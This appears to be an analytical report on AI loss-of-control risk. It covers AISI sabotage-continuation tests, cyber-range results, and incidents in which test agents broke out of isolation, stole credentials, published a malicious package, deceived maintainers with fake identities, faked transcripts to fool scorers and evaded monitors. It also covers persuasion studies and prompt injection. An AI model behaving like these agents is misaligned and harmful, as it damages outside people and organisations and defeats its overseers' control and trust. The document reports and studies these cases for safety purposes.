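AI companies already give models considerable authority over the companies' research, so tests of research sabotage resemble real use more closely than war games do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran such tests on four Claude models: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, and pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

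AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests of four models in 297 scenarios. In each scenario, a model worked as a research agent inside an AI company and had to finish a whole task without human help. Some of the research threatened the model's own continued operation, which might give it a motive to interfere. Another model graded the transcripts and people reviewed them. They found no case in which a model started sabotage unprompted.

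AISI then tested what a model would do if sabotage was already under way. A separate model generated a realistic record of an agent sabotaging its research, and AISI cut the record off partway and gave it to the tested model as that model's own history. The tested model could either report and correct the sabotage or continue it. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent and Opus 4.7 in none.

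Mythos Preview was also much more likely to hide what it was doing. Where the history included reasoning about sabotage and the model carried on, its private reasoning conflicted with what it told the user in 65 percent of cases. For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 the figure was 5 to 8 percent. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, stress that Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of earlier models. The difference is much larger for hidden sabotage. If the overall rates also hold for this group of cases, Mythos Preview continued sabotage and concealed it in about

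$$0.07 \times 0.65 \approx 4.6\%$$

of them, compared with between 0.15 and 0.32 percent for the two older models. Hidden sabotage is more dangerous because a reviewer who reads only the model's report would miss it.

AISI considers the continuation test less direct evidence of how models behave in real use, since a model may rarely be given a record like this. But it could happen at a company where one model takes over another's task on a shared project. AISI doesn't know whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to start it.

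The absence of unprompted sabotage is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a low rate. If the 297 scenarios were independent trials, this result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 percent. At that rate, about 300 of the 30,000 agents that Anthropic had running at any one time in August 2026 would be sabotaging their work. Real tasks differ from the scenarios, so the rate in practice could be much lower, or higher in some situation that AISI didn't test.

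A model can also misuse authority without sabotaging anything. Verma and Tkeshelashvili report that an early version of Mythos Preview, asked to stop one evaluation job, shut down others as well. They see this as evidence that control can fail even when a model has no coherent hidden goal. A model that carelessly switches off too many stations on a power grid may be as dangerous to the grid's owner as one that does so on purpose.

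### Breaking into simulated networks

AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practicing attacks, to measure whether models can gain access they lack. The testers tell the model to break in, so these tests don't measure whether it would do so against its owner's wishes.

One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).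 GPT-5.5 finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts at first, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and in 3 of 10 by May.

With only ten attempts per version, the rise from three successes to six could be due to chance. It would also take only a small improvement in skill. If all 32 steps were equally hard, success rates of 30 and 60 percent would require these success rates at each step:

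$$0.30^{1/32} \approx 0.963 \qquad\qquad 0.60^{1/32} \approx 0.984$$

A model that cuts its failure rate per step from 3.7 percent to 1.6 percent doubles its chance of completing the whole attack. This helps explain why models can fail at long attacks for years and then start to succeed within a few months.

A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first, so the result was little evidence either way about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts in May. Cooling Tower is the AISI range most relevant to power stations and waterworks, but the success rate comes from only ten attempts.

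Neither range had human defenders or software that responded to attacks. AISI then spent five months building a harder one with help from SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The new range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. It has a protected computer for administrators, automated protection on its machines, and encryption or signatures on its internal traffic. AISI did not plant a route for an attacker to find. The attacker's goal was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

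Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test. In results published on 1 December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An unrelated technical fault cut one GPT-6 Astra run short, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

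Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of a high success rate under these conditions, because a true rate below 78 percent would produce a perfect score less than one time in twenty. The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, both working without human help.

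But an error in the network's setup made the test easier than AISI intended. It let the models reach protected internal services from the start, effectively placing them inside the company's outer defenses, although they still had no login details. AISI plans to test starting positions both inside and outside the network in the next version. The testers had also switched off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

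The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because more computing power or human guidance could improve the results. This is a reasonable judgment of the models' skill, but they might do worse against a real company, since the setup error and the lack of defenders both helped them.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reports more mixed results. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at three levels of difficulty and found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Yet it failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of those at the highest level, which Irregular calls Elite. These results may differ from Zero Energy's because an intruder in a whole network needs only one weak path through it, while an intruder who has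 to defeat one well-protected product can't go around it. If so, an owner might still protect a critical system by putting it behind a single, very well-tested barrier, even if the rest of the company's network is easy to enter.

The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned that the Zero Energy result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization or evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. Owners of these weaker networks can no longer assume that a model will stay out because nobody gave it access. Withholding access from one model would also do little to stop a different model run by an attacker. Haigh expects freely downloadable models to reach comparable skill during 2027, because they have lagged the best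 models by four to six months.

### Attacks beyond the authorized target

A test can also measure whether a model stays within the limits it is given. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it examined sometimes cheated on its cyber tests. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), a model cheats, in AISI's sense, if it pursues the goal of a test by doing something that the rules expressly forbid or that falls outside the test's scope. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 percent of tests.

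AISI followed this in September with a simulation that included targets outside the authorized exercise. AISI looked for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people install. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also created false identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The developers and the software were part of the simulation.

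AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the simulation were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target, but part of the 29.2 percent may be due to unclear instructions rather than disregard for clear ones.

Unlike the two older models, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgment, which it sometimes treated as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. No person had approved the request, so the access was unauthorized. The same thing could easily happen at a company that sets up automatic replies so that its agents don't wait overnight for an answer.

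OpenAI's own tests gave a more favorable result. In realistic browsing and office settings, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take excessive access, get around controls or make unauthorized transactions. Both findings can be correct. A hacking exercise already involves attacks, so the model only has to choose the wrong target, while an office task gives it little reason to attack anything. A model's good record in one job is therefore weak evidence that it will respect limits in another. OpenAI made a similar point in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), cautioning that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish reliability across settings.

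AISI switched off the safety filters that normally block attacks of this kind, so the 29.2 percent figure is more relevant to copies without those filters, such as ones a developer uses in its own research. It is not an estimate of how often a customer's copy would succeed.

### Getting access from people

A model that can't break into a system might persuade someone to give it access. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. This is limited evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, because donating, although it costs the giver money, is legal and admired and doesn't need anyone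 else's approval.

An official who guards a critical system has more reason to refuse a model's request than a stranger asked to give ten dollars to charity. If a model asks a grid engineer for control of a substation, she knows a rule forbids it, could lose her job for breaking that rule, and can call a colleague to check the model's story.

An earlier AISI study, published in *Science* in December 2025, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This suggests that the engineer's ability to check a model's claims could matter a great deal. Inaccurate claims may persuade a member of the public who hears them once, but they are more likely to fail with someone who can look at the substation's instruments.

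Yet a model may not have to change people's minds about a rule if it can trick them. Heiding and colleagues (2024) emailed 101 people and measured how many clicked on a link. Personalized messages that an AI system wrote and sent got 54 percent of recipients to click, the same share as messages by human experts, compared with 12 percent for ordinary junk mail. Like the water company's technician, the recipients didn't know what they were helping with. The study did not test whether people would hand over a password or an administrator's account, which is a much bigger step than clicking on a link.

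The risk also depends on how many people can grant access and how many must agree. Suppose an ordinary fraudster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deceiving any given employee, and AI triples that chance. (Both numbers are invented, and success at raising donations may not carry over to deceiving staff.) At a company where any one of 1,000 employees could give access, the chance that at least one is deceived rises from about 10 percent to 26 percent. If two particular officials must both agree, and they judge independently, the chance rises ninefold, but only to 9 in 100 million.

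The closest thing to a test of a determined gatekeeper dates from the early 2000s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organization that became MIRI, played a confined AI in text conversations with volunteers who had resolved not to release it. He reported that the volunteer released the AI in three of five games. The participants kept the conversations secret, and the volunteers stood to lose at most some money. A modern version could have a model, rather than a human, make improper requests over several months to trained staff who earn a bonus for refusing.

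### What the simulations leave out

Simulations differ from the real world in ways that can make models look either more or less dangerous.

| What the test leaves out | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Security staff who respond to an attack | Overstates success at intrusion |
| The first step of getting into the network | Overstates success at intrusion |
| Old, neglected and badly configured systems | Understates success against ordinary companies |
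| Larger budgets and human guidance | Understates what a determined attacker could do |
| The developer's safety filters | Overstates what ordinary customers could do |
| Physical equipment and its operators | Overstates the damage that an intrusion would cause |
| Real consequences | Probably overstates aggression in war games |
| A model that doesn't suspect a test | Uncertain, but probably understates sabotage |

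The absence of defenders is probably the most important omission for network intrusion. An intruder needs to finish before someone notices and expels it. If defenders need an average of $\tau$ hours to do this, and are equally likely to succeed in every hour, the chance that the intruder lasts $T$ hours is

$$P(\text{undisturbed}) = e^{-T/\tau}.$$

If a security team needs ten hours on average to step in, GPT-6 Astra's median run of 42.6 hours would go undisturbed only about 1 percent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours would go undisturbed about 21 percent of the time, and its fastest run, at 5.3 hours, about 59 percent. If the team needs only one hour, even the fastest run would almost always fail. Faster teams would stop more runs, but a model that fails against a given team today may succeed next year by working faster. The formula may overstate defenders' chances in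 one respect, because a capable model might work more quietly if it knew that someone was watching. Models have had no reason to do so on AISI's ranges, which carry no penalty for setting off alarms.

The networks may bias the results in the opposite direction. Zero Energy is small and free of the forgotten accounts and outdated machines that accumulate in a real company. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports the NCSC's view that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. However, the range has no cloud services, which most companies use, so a model's success there is only weak evidence about its chances against a company whose accounts and security tools are in the cloud.

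The simulations of industrial systems leave out the mechanical protection and the crews that could prevent a disaster after an intruder takes control of the software. A simulated controller can also execute every command instantly, while a real pump may jam or behave in ways its manual doesn't mention. Cooling Tower is therefore better evidence that a model could reach a plant's controls than that it could cause a lasting blackout. Owners can test the remaining barriers separately, for example by sending dangerous commands to a disconnected turbine and checking that its mechanical protection works.

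The lack of real stakes affects tests of behavior more than tests of skill. A model that commands an imaginary army may be continuing a typical war-game story, in which leaders threaten one another and somebody wins. Its decisions would then be a poor guide to what it would do with real weapons. But an owner can't be confident that a model will treat a real crisis differently, because the model might receive much the same input, a text about troop movements and a list of options.

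Models often recognize tests, which can bias the results in either direction. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those where it stated that it was a test. If models behave better when they suspect a test, a good result may show only that they noticed it. According to Verma and Tkeshelashvili, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioral tests, and did so most often in the situations that matter for loss of control. All four models in AISI's sabotage study could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when AISI asked them to. The lack of unprompted sabotage in that study is therefore much less reassuring than if the models had been unable to tell the difference.

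The bias may be reversed in hacking tests, because a model that thinks its targets are imaginary has less reason not to attack them. GPT-6 Astra might attack fewer outside targets if it believed that real people used the software, but AISI thinks it possible that the model would attempt such attacks outside a simulation. In July, during tests of other models, AISI's agents had already taken unauthorized action on the live internet, although the programmer Simon Willison quotes AISI as uncertain how far the agent in the most serious case recognized that it was dealing with real people.

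More realistic scenarios would help, but they are hard to build for capable models. In an experiment that AISI published in April 2026, an agent in an isolated test environment worked out which organization was running it, inferred the identity of one of its operators and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research. AISI had taken measures to prevent this. Evaluators who want to know what a model does when it believes nobody is testing it may have to examine its ordinary work, where mistakes have real consequences.

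## Reports of AI agents entering systems without permission

During several tests in 2026, agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI broke into companies' computers or tried to deceive members of the public. No attacker was directing the agents, and the testers had not meant them to act against anyone outside the tests. According to DHInsights, Meta also disclosed in early August that one of its models had breached an outside company during a test.

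### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent worked on an isolated computer. It could run code and download software packages from an internal server but had no direct internet connection. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

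OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for the package server, which they were supposed to use only to fetch software. They came to use it as a message board and as a way onto the internet.

This began in May, during training, with tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that linked to online documents it couldn't open. After searching at length for a solution, it tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed. Four days later, an agent that lacked a file about proteins left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed around then.

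On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. OpenAI discovered the takeover only after the agents' traffic crashed the server on 4 July. The company took the server offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

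On 8 July, agents got online again through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same software. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. They used these and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to enter its production computers on 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to administrator-level control in several clusters of servers. They copied private data and four private code repositories, and took credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also proposed a change to the company's code, but it never took effect.

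### How many agents took part, and why

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

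OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6 percent used the board. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent soon took part. Their reasoning shows they recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because it might help the group.

Pooling discoveries makes a group much more dangerous than the same number of separate agents. Suppose that a break-in needs two discoveries, and that each agent has a 1 percent chance of making either one, independently. (These numbers are invented.) Among 700 isolated agents, the chance that any single agent makes both is

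$$1 - (1 - 0.01^2)^{700} \approx 0.07.$$

If the agents share what they find, the group needs only one agent to make each discovery, and the chance rises to

$$\left(1 - 0.99^{700}\right)^2 \approx 0.998.$$

An owner who tests agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate what they can reach together. METR likewise judges that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone.

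OpenAI and METR differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's report describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags themselves. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. METR says they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

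METR's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why agents that already had the answers kept going. It also implies that hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' reason to break in, but giving them tasks they could complete might have. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

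About 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the examples METR found were small trials meant to fool the scorer rather than human reviewers. Even so, an owner who relies on transcripts to find out what agents did can't assume that capable agents will leave those transcripts intact.

### How long it took to notice

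Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after they entered its production systems. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

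OpenAI found out what had happened through a separate attack on its own computers. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in its research systems. While investigating, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that some of them matched credentials it had already replaced. That was 12 days after the agents got online in July and 23 days after the alert that staff had traced to ExploitGym. OpenAI has since become faster at detection. In the September incident described earlier, its monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes.

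The attack had mostly subsided before Hugging Face shut it down. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face's success in removing the remaining agents is therefore weaker evidence that its defenses work than it seems.

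The attack on OpenAI's own computers got less attention but came closer to a critical system. Agents gained administrator control of a cluster in the research environment, which the company used to train and test models, and obtained credentials for its store of secrets. OpenAI reports no effect on customers' data or products, but control over the training of frontier models would be a more direct route to catastrophe than a copy of Hugging Face's code.

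### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have gone online. The review found three incidents, involving six runs. In August the company found a fourth, from January, in transcripts the first search had missed.

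All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner, Irregular. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude therefore didn't have to break out of its environment to reach the internet, as OpenAI's agents did.

In one exercise, the invented target company had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, so it attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of data. In every run, the model recognized in its reasoning that the system was real but continued. According to Anthropic's later assessment, it also deleted records.

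Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and at one point tried to find money for a phone number so that it could get the email address. Early in its reasoning, Claude noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but it then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to enter the company's database.

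An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the target was real. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic's explanation of these events changed. In July the company called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude had received false information about its surroundings. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed them to both kinds of failure. It concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward whatever let them continue, and that the models were reckless about possible harm.

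The evidence for this came from rerunning the models from partway through the incidents. When Anthropic made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged the risk of harm more often but mostly kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue once it saw hints that nobody had authorized the attack. The research model usually continued in the reruns, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

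Clear instructions about which systems are off limits would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but they are a poor safeguard against a model that explains away evidence. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Before taking such an action, the newer models always stated, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so they might behave better on real systems.

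### AISI's test on the live internet

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks in late July, with the developers' hacking filters switched off. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations.

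In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, then created false identities to praise the code and press a maintainer to approve it. The Decoder reports that the episode lasted 34.5 hours and that one of the false identities claimed to have checked the code and found no malware. When someone objected in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

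The agent also sent files and messages to other people and left hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. One agent left public notes for others working on the same challenge, and later agents reused the accounts it had set up. Agents that were meant to work separately found one another through a shared service, as at OpenAI.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). These figures may exaggerate how often a model would start such behavior on its own, since some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

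AISI's monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behavior began. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that in several cases the agents had nearly succeeded and only human vigilance had stopped them.

### The cases compared

| Models | Task | Access granted | What the agents reached | Harm reported | Who noticed, and when |
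|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model and GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Use a known software flaw | Package server, no direct internet | Hugging Face, accounts on other services, OpenAI's research systems | Stolen credentials, private data and code | Hugging Face cut access after 2 days; OpenAI made the link 12 days after agents got online |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | Capture a flag in a simulation | Internet, by mistake | Outside organizations' systems | Unauthorized access | Anthropic, about 7 months later |
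| Claude Opus 4.7 | Same kind of task | Internet, by mistake | A real company's database | Stolen credentials, deleted records | Anthropic, in its July review |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Same kind of task | Internet, by mistake | PyPI, 15 systems, a security company's database | Malicious code run, stolen credentials | PyPI removed the package after about an hour; Anthropic found the case in July |
| Anthropic's research model | Same kind of task | Internet, by mistake | One company's application | Unauthorized access | The model stopped; Anthropic found the case in July |
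| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI (July) | Solve a simulated network | Internet, on purpose | A public software project and its maintainers | None found | AISI, after 3 days |

All six cases took place in hacking tests without the usual safeguards. Four began with a connection left open by mistake. Only OpenAI's agents had to get past a network barrier to get online, and they did it repeatedly.

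Agents in at least four of the cases were also stuck. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, and two of Anthropic's models couldn't reach their simulated targets. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt suggested that the task had no permitted solution. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed, so being stuck doesn't fully explain the behavior. Still, checking that a task is possible and giving the agent an acceptable way to give up seems like an easy precaution.

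None of these accounts describes an agent reaching equipment that runs a physical process. This is only mildly reassuring, because the agents weren't looking for such equipment. They went where they expected to find a flag or a clue about the scorer.

Some barriers held. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only in an isolated environment. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package, but only after it had run on 15 systems. Some of OpenAI's agents used a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, as a base for the attack, but Modal confirmed that they hadn't got past the separation between that customer and the rest of its platform. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent tried to use a stolen credential to read more of Hugging Face's systems, but the credential didn't allow this, so least privilege limited what the agent could do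 even after it had broken in.

### A weak barrier or poor security?

One can read these incidents as proof that withholding access is a weak barrier. OpenAI gave its agents no internet access, but they reached the internet anyway and then broke into the systems of a company that had not authorized them. The agents were only trying to pass a test, and the break-in was a step toward that. If such a trivial goal leads to a break-in, the owner of a dangerous system can't rely on a model having no reason to attack it.

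The opposite reading is that these were ordinary security failures with limited harm. Anthropic's models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, on systems they should never have been able to contact. OpenAI let its agents share one set of credentials and kept a test running after an alert. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software setup of its public products can reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked.

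The second reading is right about the causes. Most of these incidents would not have happened if the testers had isolated the agents properly, and Anthropic believes this is true of all four of its own incidents. But this reading is less reassuring about access as a barrier than it seems, because weak passwords and exposed credentials are common, and an agent needs only one that works. OpenAI's staff also found and closed several holes in early July, and the agents found another within days.

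The limited harm also doesn't show that the barriers worked. Agents with administrator-level control of Hugging Face's servers could have deleted data or tampered with files that other companies download. They mostly didn't, because this wouldn't have helped them with the scorer. The limited harm is therefore evidence about the agents' aims more than about the defenses. It would be stronger evidence that the defenses worked if the agents had tried to do damage and failed.

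OpenAI's public safeguards might make such incidents rare among its customers, although the company describes these results as preliminary and measured them against a kind of attack it already knew about. The safeguards also can't stop agents that run without them, which is how developers test their newest models. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

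This behavior is probably not limited to hacking tests, either. At OpenAI, it began during a task involving a spreadsheet and a missing file. In both tasks, the agents lacked something they needed and tried to get it in ways nobody had approved. Dead links and missing files are common in ordinary work. However, these agents were still in training, and released models may behave better. The first reading would gain support if released agents, with their safeguards on, broke into systems while doing office work. The second would gain support if developers isolated their tests properly, gave agents the same difficult tasks for a year or two, and had no further break-ins.

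### What incident reports cannot show

The number of published incidents depends on much more than how often agents misbehave. If agents make $N$ runs, misbehave seriously in a fraction $p$ of them, and someone notices a fraction $d$ of those cases and publishes a fraction $r$ of what they notice, the expected number of published cases is

$$N \times p \times d \times r.$$

To use invented numbers again, ten published cases could mean 40 real ones if people notice half of all cases and publish half of those, or 1,000 if both fractions are one in ten. There is reason to think that $d$ is well below one. Neither of the first two organizations Anthropic reached had noticed Claude's intrusion, and Anthropic had also missed the intrusions until it looked for them.

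Even a large search of transcripts can miss incidents. After finding the January case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. The search found no other case as serious, but it depended on signs of internet access and on the judgment of a model from the same family. METR had a similar problem at OpenAI, where it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyze transcripts too long for people to read. METR says it can't rule out that the model misled it.

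The number of uneventful runs is just as important, but developers seldom publish it. Anthropic's first review gives a rate of 6 in 141,006, or about one run in 23,500. AISI's rate was 10 in 122, or about one in 12. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times higher mostly because the runs differed, not because one organization counted more carefully. AISI gave every agent an internet connection and an especially hard task, and a third of its runs used Mythos 5, whereas many of Anthropic's runs may never have offered Claude a way out. A power company can't use either rate to predict how often its own agents would misbehave.

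Companies also have a large say in what outsiders may examine. OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigation covered, and the two organizations agreed on the questions. OpenAI could also redact information that wasn't public, although METR reports that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training or whether OpenAI's response was adequate. METR admits that it weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. Anthropic has since given METR wider access, including to transcripts from outside the incidents, for an initial eight weeks.

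The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators suspected the disclosures were a stunt to show off powerful products. This is hard to believe of the Hugging Face case, because the victim detected and announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. A more serious worry is that companies that search carefully and publish what they find will look worse than those that don't. After the first two disclosures, another law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, cautioned that they did not establish an industry pattern. After the Hugging Face attack, however, METR reported that it had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These incidents are unlikely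 to be isolated bad luck, but the list mixes faked results with real break-ins, so it can't show how often agents enter systems without permission. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models and study their training data.

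## Attacks by outsiders who take over a model or its permissions

No criminal directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Attackers who do direct a model use its skill, or the authority its owner gave it, to carry out their own plans. The model can behave just as its developer hoped and still do the damage, because the attacker can hide what the task is for.

An outsider can hijack an agent that already holds permissions, steal or tamper with a model, or use a model under their own control to break into other people's systems.

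### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the weakness behind hijacking in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), long before anyone built AI agents. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging information. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with debugging information.

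The compiler was acting for both the company and the user, but the operating system checked only whether the compiler itself could write to the file. Hardy proposed that the user hand over a permission along with the file name. The compiler would then write the user's file with the user's rights and the statistics with the company's rights.

An AI agent has a worse version of this problem. The compiler handled file names and commands as different kinds of input, but a language model receives its owner's instructions and the emails and web pages it reads as one stream of text, and nothing in the software reliably marks which words carry authority. Prompt injection exploits this. Developers train models to ignore instructions from outsiders, which makes the models less likely to obey them but doesn't rule it out.

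An outsider can hijack a model even when its user makes no mistake. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail and documents. A single incoming email could cause Copilot to send internal data to an outsider without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported that it had affected no customers.

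### How often hijacking works

In the safety tests reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the success rate of attacks depended strongly on the setting. When the model operated a computer through its screen without additional safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6 percent of scenarios. Safeguards lowered the second figure to 57.1 percent. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded even after 200 attempts.

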